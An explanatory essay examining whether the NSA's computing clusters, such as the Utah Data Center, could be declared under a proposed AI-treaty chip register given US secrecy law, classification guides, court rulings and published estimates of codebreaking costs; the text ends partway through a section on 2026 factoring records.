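# Signals-Intelligence Secrecy and the Declaration of Intelligence Agency Computing

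## What an AI declaration would ask, and what intelligence agencies compute

Signals intelligence is intelligence gained by intercepting communications and other electronic signals. Much of what an agency intercepts is encrypted, so agencies also do cryptanalysis, or codebreaking, which means breaking encryption without the key. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) does both. Its mission statement in the Department of Defense's *FY 2026 Military Construction Project Data* (2025) puts it in charge of the government's cryptology, a term the statement uses to cover both signals intelligence and cybersecurity.

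Work of this kind needs large computers, which have become a subject for arms control. Researchers who want governments to limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed international agreements that start with each state formally declaring its computing clusters (groups of linked computers) to other states or to an international body. Training the most capable AI models takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, so a list of who has the chips shows roughly who could train such a model. An intelligence cluster, which an agency runs or has others run for it, in its own building or a leased one, can contain the same chips.

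The NSA's data center at Camp Williams, a National Guard base south of Salt Lake City in Utah, shows how a declaration could conflict with secrecy. Under one draft agreement, the United States would have to register the site's location, the type and number of its AI chips, their serial numbers and the connections between them, and China would receive the entry. The NSA has published the site's location and power demand, but when a reporter asked about its data capacity in 2013, a spokeswoman said that was classified, according to WYSU's *Amid Data Controversy, NSA Builds Its Biggest Data Farm* (2013).

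### The register in Article V

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a proposed treaty article by article, with a commentary. The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that wants a worldwide halt to the development of AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. No such register exists, and the drafters concede that the political will for one does not exist yet either. The draft is still a useful example because it specifies which facts a state would hand over, how often, and to whom.

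The draft uses two units. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on floating-point numbers, the format in which computers handle fractions, and the size of an AI training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. The draft would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. The H100-equivalent measures computing capacity. One unit is the capacity of an H100, an Nvidia AI chip that performs 990 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format that the draft takes as its standard.

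Article V applies to any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Chips count as one cluster if they stand in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are networked to work on the same task. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose the number by working back from the training limits. In a shorter 8-bit format an H100 runs about twice as fast, and real training keeps a chip busy perhaps half the time, so the two adjustments cancel out:

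16 × 990 trillion × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second

At that rate, a cluster reaches 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in 7.3 days but needs two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. Somebody with an undeclared cluster just under the threshold could therefore do small training runs, but a prohibited run would be impractical.

This threshold is very low for an intelligence agency, since three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building would cross it. Saying that its machines have nothing to do with AI would not help an agency, because the draft's definition of an AI chip includes hardware that its owner could effectively repurpose for AI, and its list of examples of covered clusters ends with "every supercomputer". A device that can only attack a single type of cipher might fall outside the definition, because it is hard to call an AI chip on this wording, but the draft leaves the exact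 definition to an annex that nobody has written.

The first register would fall due within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force. For all AI chips in covered clusters it must give:

- the location;
- the type of chip;
- the quantity;
- serial numbers or other unique identifiers, where available;
- the interconnects, that is, the links that join the chips.

States would then send an updated register at least every 90 days, and would give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. The updates matter as much as the first entry because they would show how fast an agency is buying chips, when it retires old ones, and whether it has suddenly doubled the size of a site.

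Registers go to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's administrative organ. Article X obliges the body's information division to protect state secrets, but paragraph 4(b) of the same article requires the body to pass everything it receives or generates, including registers, to the United States and China without filtering or withholding any of it. Both countries would use the material in their own verification efforts, built on their existing intelligence services. The confidentiality rules would therefore keep an American entry from the press and from third countries but deliver it to the Chinese intelligence community, from whom the NSA most wants to keep it. Chinese agencies would be in the same position towards Washington. The entry for a British cluster would go to both countries, and Britain would have no matching right under the paragraph to see theirs.

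The commentary on Article V cites the 1991 START I treaty as a precedent for rivals exchanging this sort of information. Under that treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union shared the coordinates and site diagrams of their declared strategic arms in a classified side agreement. Unlike missile bases, however, an intelligence agency's computing sites may be used to collect intelligence on the state that receives the list.

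### What the NSA uses large computers for

*NSA and the Supercomputer Industry* is a first-hand account, though an old one, published in 1995 in *Cryptologic Quarterly*, the NSA's internal journal. The article was marked Top Secret, and the NSA released it with some passages removed in September 2012 under the Freedom of Information Act. A disclaimer on the first page attributes the opinions to the author, who worked in the Office of Cryptanalytic Processing, and not to the agency.

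According to the article, the NSA depended heavily on supercomputers, mainly for cryptanalysis, and used them at every stage of that work. Mathematicians did basic research on ciphers. Other staff did what the agency calls diagnosis, working out what an unknown cipher system is and how it behaves. Once they understood a system, they developed an attack on it. The last stage was daily exploitation, the routine decryption of intercepted traffic to produce intelligence. A smaller share of the machines processed signals or helped protect the United States' own cipher systems.

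Some codebreaking attacks that began on the supercomputers later moved to fast desktop machines or to special-purpose devices built for a particular job. A count of an agency's general-purpose chips may therefore be a better measure of its research than of its daily output. The special-purpose devices are the most likely to fall outside the draft's definition of an AI chip.

The article also says the NSA had built "the largest single-site, single-mission supercomputer complex in the world". The two qualifiers exclude laboratories with several missions and organisations with machines in several places, and the released text gives no count of machines alongside the claim. The author was also arguing that Washington should support the American supercomputer industry, and Cray Research in particular, and so had a reason to stress how much the agency bought. The claim is still informative because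 reviewers left it in, along with the list of uses, when they removed names and several passages from the document in 2012.

The author thought raw speed was a poor guide to usefulness. New machines with many processors working in parallel had high theoretical peak speeds, but most programmers fell well short of them. Researchers and diagnosis staff often did better on older designs with large shared memories. Parallel machines are best suited to problems that split neatly into independent pieces, and these were only a small fraction of the agency's problems. This is evidence about 1995; hardware has changed a great deal since then, and the mix of problems probably has too. But it does show that people inside the agency did not equate operations per second with the power to break codes.

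### The Utah Data Center on paper

An intelligence agency can use a computing cluster to break codes, and also to store and search what it has intercepted. The press has mostly described the NSA's Utah data center as a storage site. The NSA has not described the work there in any detail. Its press release *Groundbreaking Ceremony Held for $1.2 Billion Utah Data Center* (2011) gives the purpose as support for the nation's cybersecurity. Physical details are much easier to find, because Congress had to pay for the building and contractors had to bid for it.

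The usual power figure for the Utah Data Center is 65 megawatts, and government documents support it. The Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2011 Budget Estimates* (2010) describe a data center with a "technical load" of 65 megawatts spread across the raised floor. This is the design capacity for the computing equipment, not measured consumption, and it excludes cooling. The Army Corps of Engineers used the same number in its notice to builders, which is preserved in HigherGov's *Utah Data Center* (2009). The figure comes from an earlier Corps plan, reported by Data Center Knowledge, for a first phase of 30 megawatts and a possible expansion of 35.

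The site's technical load is very large relative to the draft's threshold. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so two of them, with 16 chips, would use roughly one three-thousandth of that load. It is not public whether the NSA keeps AI chips in Utah. If it keeps even a few racks there, Article V would apply.

Some accounts give the Utah data center's floor area as 1 million square feet and others as 1.5 million, and both are right because the larger figure includes support facilities. Nextgov's *Army awards $1.2 billion contract for NSA data center in Utah* (2010) gives the Army Corps of Engineers' breakdown: 100,000 square feet of raised floor for servers and storage, 900,000 for technical support and offices, and another 500,000 for support facilities such as the substation and fuel storage. Only the raised-floor figure is relevant to computing. The Salt Lake Tribune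 reported that the raised floor is divided into four separate halls. Spread evenly over that floor, the technical load is 650 watts per square foot.

**Cost.** The NSA's press release gives $1.2 billion, the value of the construction contract. The budget request gives $1,529.5 million, which also includes contingency, supervision and design. An NSA official used the rounded figure of $1.5 billion in an email that The Salt Lake Tribune (2013) obtained through a state records request. Dayton Daily News' *Electrical problems at NSA’s new data warehouse* gives $1.7 billion, which may come from the grand total on the budget form, $1,737.9 million. That total adds property already in the site's inventory.

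The opening date of the NSA's Utah data center is less clear. The agency held a ribbon-cutting on 30 May 2013, and MuckRock's *Here's who the NSA invited to celebrate the opening* later made public the agency's own papers about the event. The NSA planned to open the center on 1 October 2013, but electrical surges destroyed equipment. Vermont Public's *NSA says it has mitigated meltdowns at Utah data farm* (2013) reported that the Army Corps of Engineers was still completing its final inspection that October. The budget form had listed May 2014 as the completion date from the start.

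The Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2012 Budget Estimates* (2011) also disclose an NSA facility outside Utah, a High Performance Computing Center at the agency's headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland, with a technical load of 60 megawatts and a cost of $860.6 million. Such disclosures continue in the Department of War's *FYDP*, the construction plan for 2027 to 2031, which lists a further NSA "mission facility" at Camp Williams, in instalments of $50 million, $220 million and $201 million. In the box for an installation's mission on the 2011 and 2012 budget forms, the NSA's entries state only that agency activities are classified. The rest of the form, including the floor loading and the cooling system, is stamped "Unclassified".

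Set beside the register, the published record on Utah looks like this:

| Article V entry | Public record on the Utah Data Center |
|---|---|
| Location | Published by the NSA and in the defense budget |
| Type of AI chip | Not published |
| Quantity | Not published; the power and floor area set an upper limit |
| Serial numbers | Not published |
| Interconnects | Not published |
| Update every 90 days | Nothing comparable; budget documents appear once a year |

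### Two claims inside one objection

An agency that refuses to declare such a site could be making either of two claims, and they need different evidence.

One claim is that the size of an agency's computing reveals its capability. A rival that knows the type, number and connections of the agency's chips could try to calculate which ciphers the agency can break, or how much intercepted traffic it can store and search, and then change its own encryption or habits. The strength of this claim depends on how precise the calculation can be. The agency has a real secret to protect if the rival can work out from the chip count whether a particular cipher is within reach, but the rival learns little if the answer is still uncertain by a factor of a thousand.

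The other is that anyone who knows where a cluster is can photograph it, watch who comes and goes, tap or cut its cables, and attack it in a war. The draft agreement gives this worry some support. Its commentary recommends gathering chips in declared facilities partly because they are then "easier to surveil and strike in a crisis of confidence", and Article XII allows sabotage and military action, as a last resort, against a state that is breaking the rules. Scher and colleagues want the clusters to be vulnerable because, in their scheme, this deters cheating.

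The argument for keeping locations secret barely applies to Utah, because the agency invited reporters to the ribbon-cutting there. It is stronger for an intelligence cluster in a rented hall whose tenant has not been publicly named. Yet Article V requires declaring the chips and the address, but not the user's name. Such a hall could appear in the register among thousands of commercial sites, unless the agency revealed its presence by requesting the gentler inspections that the draft offers to sensitive sites.

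## What secrecy law and classification rules protect

When the NSA spokeswoman called the Utah site's data capacity classified, she was describing its legal status, not whether a rival would gain anything from knowing it. Much of American secrecy law doesn't require the agency to address that second question. The relevant rules are two statutes, a presidential order, and the NSA's own classification guides, two of which have leaked.

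### Two statutes with no test of harm

Section 6 of the National Security Agency Act of 1959 (now 50 U.S.C. § 3605) bars reading any law as requiring disclosure of the NSA's organisation or functions, any information about its activities, or the names, titles, salaries or number of its employees. A list of the chips in an NSA building would be information about its activities on almost any interpretation.

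The Department of Defense asked Congress for section 6. In *Founding Church of Scientology of Washington, D. C. v. National Security Agency*, the appeals judge Robinson (1979) recounted that the immediate aim was to end the Civil Service Commission's oversight of NSA staffing, which would have opened secret work to inspection. The department also wanted wider protection, and got it. But Robinson pointed out that section 6 only stops others from forcing disclosure. The NSA may still disclose what it likes, so it broke no law when it announced the Utah Data Center's location.

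Section 6 would probably block a citizen's request for the Utah chip count under the Freedom of Information Act. It would not stop a government that had joined an AI agreement from choosing to send the count abroad. The meaning of "any other law" could be disputed, because a ratified treaty is also law in the United States. If a treaty simply required the United States to register its clusters, the NSA might argue that section 6 exempted its own. Drafters could remove the doubt by naming intelligence agencies in the text.

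Section 798 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to knowingly pass classified information about communications intelligence to an unauthorised person or to publish it. The section also covers information about the design, construction, use and maintenance of any device for cryptographic or communications-intelligence purposes, which would include an NSA supercomputer. An official who sent the Chinese embassy a classified list of the agency's chips would be committing this crime. Prosecutors would have to show that an agency had restricted the information for reasons of national security, but not that the list did any damage.

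Even so, section 798 would not block a declaration. It defines an "unauthorized person" as someone whom neither the president nor the head of a designated intelligence agency has authorised to receive the information. If the president authorised the staff of the Coalition Technical Body and the Chinese officials who would read the register, sending them the same list would not be a crime under this section.

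### The order that does require a reason

Classification rests on a presidential order, *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009), which set the current rules. Those rules still applied in August 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the National Archives body that supervises classification across the government.

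Under the order, an official may classify information only if its unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security and the official can "identify or describe" that damage. The classification level depends on the expected damage: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. An official who has significant doubts about the need to classify information must leave it unclassified.

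The information must also belong to a listed category, and information about an intelligence cluster could fit two of them. Section 1.4(c) covers intelligence activities, sources and methods, and cryptology. Section 1.4(g) covers "vulnerabilities or capabilities" of systems and installations. These terms correspond quite closely to the two claims an agency could make against a declaration, one about the cluster's size (capabilities) and one about its location (vulnerabilities).

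Section 1.7(a) bans classifying anything to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. The NSA could not lawfully classify a chip count to hide that half the chips stood idle or that it had paid too much for them. But an outsider would have trouble detecting such a motive, because a classified document has to give only a concise reason for its classification, and a category number is enough. The official who classifies it must be able to describe the damage disclosure could cause, but need not write that description on the document.

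The order also allows exceptions to secrecy. In exceptional cases, an agency head may release information that still meets the standard for classification if the public interest in disclosure outweighs the damage. The Director of National Intelligence may declassify information about sources, methods and activities after consulting the agency that produced it. The extent of this discretion came into question in July 2026, when DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants*, reported the president's remark about Bill Pulte, a member of his administration. A former official warned that careless use of the power could ruin cyber exploits, harm relations with foreign governments and get people killed, but did not mention computer inventories.

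Time limits on classification would do little to help an AI register. The order forbids indefinite classification and sets 25 years as the usual maximum, but an agency head may hold back older records if their release would impair American cryptologic systems or activities. The NSA's 1995 article on its supercomputers was released 17 years later, with parts removed. A register updated every 90 days would need the figures while the machines were still running.

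### The NSA's guide to cryptanalysis

Under the order, a limited number of officials decide what is secret, and agencies must write those decisions into classification guides. Most people who mark a document Secret copy the marking from a guide and don't judge for themselves whether disclosure would cause damage. The guides are therefore the best written evidence of what an agency wants to protect in practice.

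Two NSA guides, one to cryptanalysis and one to quantum computing, are public because Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of the agency's files in 2013. The American Civil Liberties Union hosts both. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, also hosts a copy of the cryptanalysis guide, with a file name that refers to The Guardian and 5 September 2013. The guides were working instructions for staff, which makes them more candid than a press release, but they date from 2005 and 2011, and the agency may have replaced them since.

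The NSA's *Classification Guide for Cryptanalysis* (2005), numbered 02-12, has ten entries. In the guide, "exploiting" a system means defeating its protection to obtain intelligence. Second Party partners are the signals-intelligence agencies of Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

| Fact about the NSA | Classification |
|---|---|
| 1. It exploits cryptographic devices and systems | Unclassified |
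| 2. It works with Second Party partners on this | Confidential |
| 3. It works with other, unspecified foreign partners on this | Secret |
| 4. It exploits accidental weaknesses in security products, with neither weakness nor product named | Unclassified |
| 5. It modifies the cryptography in products to make them exploitable | Top Secret at least |
| 6. It has techniques for exploiting the cryptography in commercial products and in targets' own systems | Unclassified |
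| 7. It can recover cryptovariables, such as keys | Confidential |
| 8. It succeeds in exploiting such systems, with none named | Unclassified |
| 9. It succeeds in exploiting a named system | Top Secret at least |
| 10. It gets cryptographic details of commercial systems through relationships with industry | Top Secret at least |

Under the guide, the fact that the NSA breaks commercial encryption is Unclassified, but naming a system it breaks raises the classification to at least Top Secret. The guide gives no reason beyond the category number 1.4(c), which in 2005 referred to the matching paragraph of an earlier order. The likely reason is that people who learn the NSA can break a particular product will stop using it or repair it. If they know only that the NSA can break some products, they have no obvious way to tell which ones to avoid or repair.

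None of the ten entries covers the number, type or size of the agency's computers. This does not prove that the NSA considers those facts harmless, because it has other guides, and the spokeswoman's answer about Utah suggests that some rule covers data capacity. Entry 6 also includes a remark that additional details will raise the classification, and an NSA employee might well count the machine that runs a technique as one such detail. Still, the guide shows where the agency drew its sharpest line in codebreaking, and a register in the form of Article V would stay on the unclassified side because it would list chips and connections without naming any system the agency had broken.

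Entries 5 and 10 also make hardware a weaker guide to capability. If the agency has secretly altered a product or learned its design from the manufacturer, it may need very little computing to read the traffic. A rival could not detect that access by counting chips.

### Signs of serious intent

The closest thing to a written rule about size is in a guide that NSA staff used for research on quantum computers (NSA, 2011). A large enough quantum computer could break RSA and other common forms of public-key encryption, which protect much of the world's internet traffic. Under the guide, the agency's general interest in the field is unclassified, including the fact that it does quantum research, pays outside scientists to do more of it, and sees the potential for codebreaking.

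Secrecy starts at a certain scale. The guide calls open research Level A and classified research Level B, and as of 2011 a project belonged to Level B if it reached any one of three sizes:

- a detailed engineering design for 51 or more physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer;
- a working, highly accurate device with 21 or more physical qubits;
- three or more logical qubits, meaning groups of physical qubits that detect and correct errors, running well enough to work together.

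Here the NSA did use the size of a machine to decide what to hide. These numbers were themselves classified Secret, and the drafters expected them to change as scientists outside the agency caught up.

The drafters gave their reasons, while the cryptanalysis guide gives none. They wanted to keep adversaries from learning of the NSA's plans for large-scale development, and to withhold research that "might imply, rightly or wrongly, serious intent" to build quantum computers for codebreaking. "Rightly or wrongly" matters because a government that believes the NSA is close to such a machine may change its encryption early, and the NSA would then lose access even if the belief is false.

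Several entries follow from this. The existence or nonexistence of any plan to build a quantum computer big enough for codebreaking is Top Secret. Special materials for classified codebreaking machines are Secret, and the guide adds that building any special facilities needed to produce them indicates commitment beyond open research. The reason for a significant change in the size or direction of the research program is Confidential, but that entry does not mention the change itself.

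An agency could argue by analogy that a register updated every 90 days would reveal the same kind of information. If the entry for one site doubled in a quarter, a rival would know that the agency was serious about something. The analogy partly holds, but it is weaker for AI chips than for quantum computers because AI chips have many uses. A quantum computer of the size described in the guide would have one obvious purpose at the NSA. Ten thousand AI chips could be used to translate intercepted phone calls, search stored messages, train a language model or attack a cipher, and a rival could not tell which from the purchase.

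The government's own conduct also counts against extending the rule to ordinary supercomputing centers. In 2011, the year of the quantum guide, the Pentagon published the technical load of the NSA's computing center at Fort Meade. Officials evidently did not think the electrical scale of such a center revealed intent the way a quantum production plant would.

### The mosaic argument in court

An agency that cannot show harm from disclosing a chip count alone can use the mosaic argument, which holds that an adversary can combine individually harmless facts to uncover a secret. The government has used this argument to oppose publishing even the Utah site's water consumption and the annual total of the intelligence budget.

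*Halkin v. Helms* (Robb, 1978) is the classic judicial statement of the argument. Twenty-seven people and organisations that had opposed the Vietnam War sued over the NSA's interception of their international messages. They wanted the agency to admit or deny that it had acquired the messages. They argued that a bare yes or no would not expose the NSA's methods or the circuits it was monitoring.

Robb, writing for a federal appeals court in Washington, called this naive. Each plaintiff knew which circuits his own messages had used, and so did the foreign organisations at the other end. A foreign government that had corresponded with several plaintiffs could compare those whose messages the NSA had acquired with those whose messages it had not, and work out which circuits the agency monitored and perhaps how. Robb compared modern intelligence work to building a mosaic from thousands of innocuous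 pieces. The court let the government keep silent, even about a program for copying telegrams. The trial judge had ordered answers about that program because so much about it was already public.

The Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). The case concerned MKULTRA, a CIA program of research on controlling human behaviour that ran from 1953 to 1966 and involved at least 80 institutions and 185 private researchers. Two requesters asked for the names. The CIA named the 59 institutions that consented and withheld the names of the other 21 and of all the researchers. The Court held that the researchers were intelligence sources, which a 1947 statute allowed the agency to protect. It also let the agency withhold the institutions' names, because an observer who knew the project could deduce from a university's name who had done the work there.

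*Sims* is closer to the problem of the rented hall than to that of the chip count. A hall's address in a register might let a knowledgeable observer identify the tenant, just as a university's name might let one identify a researcher. In both *Halkin* and *Sims*, the judges could follow the inference from the disclosed fact to the secret one. A mosaic argument about chips would need a similar chain of inference from the number of processors to a particular cipher or body of intercepted traffic.

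Under section 6, the NSA often does not have to explain how a disclosure would cause harm. The activists Tom Hayden and Jane Fonda asked the agency for its records about them, and it refused to release foreign intelligence reports that mentioned them. Wilkey (1979), in *Hayden v. National Security Agency/Central Security Service*, upheld the refusal on two grounds. The first was the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for properly classified documents, which required the agency to give specific reasons to expect harm. The judges found that it had done so, partly in a Top Secret statement of which the requesters' lawyer received only several paragraphs. The second was section 6, which required the agency to show only that the documents concerned an NSA activity. Wilkey wrote that a specific showing of harm was "irrelevant" under section 6 because Congress had already decided that disclosing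 NSA activities is potentially harmful.

In 1959, Congress made that decision for all of the agency's work at once. A court applying it does not examine whether a particular fact, such as the number of processors in Utah, would help anyone, so an NSA win under section 6 is poor evidence that disclosing the fact would be dangerous.

The NSA does not always win in court. In the *Founding Church* case, the Scientologists asked for the agency's records on them, and it replied that it had no file. Documents from another lawsuit then showed that it held at least 16 relevant items, and it found 15 of them in warehouse storage. Its information officer swore that releasing them would reveal "certain functions and activities" and endanger national security, but gave no further explanation in public. Robinson found the statement "far too conclusory" and sent the case back to the trial court. He wrote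 that, judging from the statement alone, the documents might concern operations that were already well known. He also warned against reading "activities" so broadly that it covered everything the agency does.

That ruling was about the quality of the NSA's explanation. Robinson accepted that section 6 would protect the documents if the NSA could show that they exposed its ability to intercept particular circuits. Wilkey's opinion, from the same court later that year, was more lenient about what the agency has to prove. Together, the two decisions require the NSA to explain how a document relates to its work but, under section 6, not how releasing it would cause harm.

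### Who can see the whole mosaic

Agencies argue that courts should defer to them because judges see only a few pieces of the relevant information. Robb quoted an earlier ruling that a fact which looks trivial to the uninformed may matter greatly to someone with a broad view, and that courts are "ill-equipped" to acquire that view. Later judges largely accepted this argument. In a brief to the Supreme Court, the Justice Department (1989) described how an appeals court, relying on *Sims*, declined to second-guess the CIA director's judgement unless there was bad faith or some other compelling sign of error. Formally, courts review classification afresh while deferring to the executive's expertise, as the Justice Department explains in its guide to the Freedom of Information Act.

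This argument has some merit, because a judge cannot know what a foreign service has already collected. But the agency does not fully know either, and the argument has no clear limit, since almost any fact about an agency could reveal something when combined with others.

Critics reply, partly on official evidence, that the people judges defer to have long classified too much. *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, written by Lauren Harper and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in September 2026, cites the Moynihan Commission, a bipartisan body that studied government secrecy in the 1990s. The commission found a deeply rooted culture of secrecy in the executive branch and recommended a law allowing classification only where there was a demonstrable need. Congress largely ignored the recommendation, though it did pass the Reducing Over-Classification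 Act, which President Obama signed in October 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*.

The last government-wide count, for 2017, was 58,501 original classification decisions and 49 million derivative ones, in which someone applied an existing decision to a new document. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, the oversight office then stopped publishing the numbers because the agencies' data were so poor. If the 2017 figures are even roughly right, there were more than 800 derivative decisions for every original one. The duty to identify damage applies to original decisions. In nearly all cases, the person marking the document was instead following a guide or copying an earlier marking.

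In August 2026 the director of ISOO, Michael Thomas, reported that the panel with the final say on declassification had more than 1,200 appeals waiting. More than half were there because an agency had missed its deadline for an initial response or a final decision. He wrote that the government had tried to keep some secrets "too long". His complaint carries more weight than the same one from a campaigner because he oversees the system.

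None of these figures is specific to cryptology, and a backlog is better evidence of delay than of mistaken classification. An agency that classifies too much in general may still be right to classify information about its chips. But the record does undermine treating a classification marking as proof that disclosure would be dangerous.

The case for deferring to the agency is also less persuasive outside a courtroom. A president deciding whether to sign an AI agreement could order the NSA to open its files to cleared advisers, who would see as much of the mosaic as the agency does. They would have good reason to take the agency's argument seriously, because under the draft agreement a rival intelligence service that has many other pieces would read the list. But they could also demand that the agency supply the steps missing from its argument.

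Section 1.7(e) of Obama's order already contains a suitable test. An agency may classify a compilation of unclassified facts only if together they reveal an association or relationship that the separate facts do not, and that meets the normal standard for secrecy. To classify a register entry this way, the NSA would have to name what a rival could learn from combining the chips, the links between them and the address. The most obvious candidate is how fast the agency could run a particular attack on a cipher.

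## What a cluster's size reveals about codebreaking

The size of a cluster should affect the speed of an attack on a cipher most when the attack is brute force, which means trying every possible key until one works, because ten times the hardware can try ten times as many keys in the same time. Outsiders can estimate this speed for the Utah Data Center because the government has published its technical load of 65 megawatts.

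### Trying every key

A key of *n* bits is a string of *n* zeros and ones. There are 2<sup>n</sup> such strings, so each extra bit doubles the number an attacker may have to try.

The calculation also needs the energy that a machine spends on each trial, which the NSA has not published for its own machines. Bitcoin mining offers a proxy, because miners repeat one short cryptographic calculation as often and as cheaply as they can, on chips that do nothing else. Assume that a codebreaking chip does as well as an efficient mining machine of the mid-2020s, at roughly 15 joules per trillion trials. Assume also that the NSA fills the whole Utah site with such chips and gives them no other work. The site's speed would then be:

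65 million joules per second ÷ 15 joules per trillion trials ≈ 4.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> trials per second

That comes to about 2<sup>87</sup> trials a year. The table shows how long the site would need to try every key of a given length, and how that time changes if its real power is a tenth or ten times the published figure. On average, the site would find the right key in half the time shown.

| Key length | 6.5 megawatts | 65 megawatts | 650 megawatts |
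|---|---|---|---|
| 56 bits | 0.2 seconds | 0.02 seconds | 0.002 seconds |
| 80 bits | 32 days | 3 days | 8 hours |
| 112 bits | 380 million years | 38 million years | 3.8 million years |
| 128 bits | 25 trillion years | 2.5 trillion years | 250 billion years |

Knowing which column is right would barely help a target choose a cipher, because in all three a 56-bit key is unsafe and a 128-bit key is safe. To try every 128-bit key within a year, the NSA would need 2.5 trillion sites like the one in Utah, which would use about 900 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A tenfold error in the site's power changes the result by only 3.3 bits, much less than the gaps between available key lengths. AES, the most widely used cipher of this kind, takes keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits.

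Size matters slightly more to someone who protects files with a password. Twelve random keyboard characters allow about 2<sup>79</sup> combinations, which the site would try in 30 hours. Thirteen characters would take it four months, and fourteen would take 31 years. A rival who underestimated the site's size tenfold could compensate by adding one character.

The register in the draft agreement would list AI chips, which are much worse at brute-force key search than mining chips. If AI chips used a thousand times as much energy per trial, which is a plausible guess, a site with as much power as the one in Utah would need nine years to find an 80-bit key, instead of three days with mining chips. So even for brute force, a rival would gain more from knowing the type of chip than from a precise count.

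### The cost of breaking Diffie-Hellman

A cluster's size matters more for public-key encryption, which lets two people who have never met agree on a secret over an open line. This encryption relies on mathematical problems whose structure gives attackers shortcuts, so its keys have to be much longer. An 862-bit RSA key is about as strong as a 74-bit key for an ordinary cipher, according to the blog post *New RSA number factored*.

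The most detailed public estimate of what such an attack would cost an intelligence agency concerns another system, Diffie-Hellman key exchange. Two computers openly agree on a large prime number *p* and a base *g*. One picks a secret number *a* and sends the remainder when *g<sup>a</sup>* is divided by *p*. The other does the same with a secret *b*. Each combines its own secret with the number it received to compute the remainder of *g<sup>ab</sup>*, from which both derive their key. An eavesdropper sees *p*, *g* and the two transmitted numbers, but not *a* or *b*. The best known attack is to compute the secret exponent from one of the transmitted numbers, a task called the discrete logarithm problem.

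The best method for this is the number field sieve, which has four stages:

1. The attacker selects a suitable polynomial, which takes little of the total time.
2. In sieving, the attacker searches a vast range of numbers for those that split entirely into small primes.
3. In the linear algebra stage, the attacker arranges the results in an enormous matrix and solves it.
4. In the descent, the attacker uses the solution to find the secret behind one particular message.

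The first three stages depend only on the prime and not on the intercepted message, which is used only in the descent. An attacker can therefore do them once and then quickly break every exchange that uses the same prime. This mattered because millions of servers shared a handful of standard primes, as Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues showed in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015). They tested the attack on two 512-bit primes. Preparation took a week for each, after which the median time to break an individual exchange was 70 seconds.

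Many servers used 1024-bit primes, which were too large for the team to attack. In the updated paper, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) estimate that preparing for one such prime would take about 6 million core-years, where a core-year is one processor core running for a year. Breaking each exchange would then take another 30 core-days. In 2015 the team had estimated that hardware able to prepare one prime a year would cost "hundreds of millions of dollars". By 2019 the estimate was $13 million, with $8 million for 3 million custom sieving chips and $5 million for the linear algebra. The linear algebra figure is less certain because it assumes that custom chips would cut the cost of a conventional supercomputer by a factor of 80, as another group had estimated for factoring.

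Adrian and colleagues compared these costs with the leaked American intelligence budget. The government's cryptologic program, which includes the NSA, had a budget of $10.5 billion in 2012, about 800 times the later hardware estimate. The 2013 request prioritized "groundbreaking cryptanalytic capabilities" and included increases of more than $100 million each for two codebreaking programs, Cryptanalytic IT Systems ($247 million) and PEO Program C ($360 million).

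The attack would have been worth the money. The team calculated from 2015 internet scans that breaking one 1024-bit prime would let an attacker decrypt traffic to about two-thirds of virtual private networks (VPNs) of a common type and a quarter of servers that use SSH, a protocol for logging in remotely. NSA documents published by Der Spiegel also fit the theory, describing a system that sent intercepted VPN handshakes to high-performance computers and received decryption keys.

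The study comes close to testing the mosaic argument. Fourteen specialists stood in for a rival service. They had budget lines for individual programs and a diagram of the decryption system, far more than the register would contain. They concluded that an NSA break was plausible and consistent with the documents, but they could not rule out other explanations. They noted that the agency also had router implants that let it decrypt the same kind of traffic.

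Their cost estimate also fell more than tenfold between the two versions. A rival with an exact inventory of every NSA building would have drawn different conclusions from it in 2015 and 2019.

The paper urged server operators to use primes of at least 2048 bits or to move to elliptic curves, a different form of Diffie-Hellman. An agency could argue that suspicion alone is harmful enough, because any target that took this advice became harder to read. But the advice did not depend on knowing what computers the NSA had. The team based its cost estimate on its own experiments and published research, and found the number of vulnerable servers by scanning the internet. The budget only confirmed that the agency could afford the attack, which few people would have doubted given that it was spending $1.2 billion on a building.

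### The factoring records of September 2026

Since then, attacks on keys of almost this size have become cheap enough for private companies. The recent records concern RSA, which an attacker can break by finding the two secret primes whose product is the public key, a process called factoring. Researchers measure progress by factoring a set of challenge numbers that RSA Security once published with cash prizes.

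The 2020 factoring record was RSA-250, an 829-bit number. Factoring it took about 2,700 core-years, including 2,450 for sieving, according to *RSA-250 Factored* (2020), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog. Emmanuel Thomé, who worked on that record and on the Diffie-Hellman study, told a reporter for Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* that he expected the next number, RSA-260, to take about three times as much computing.

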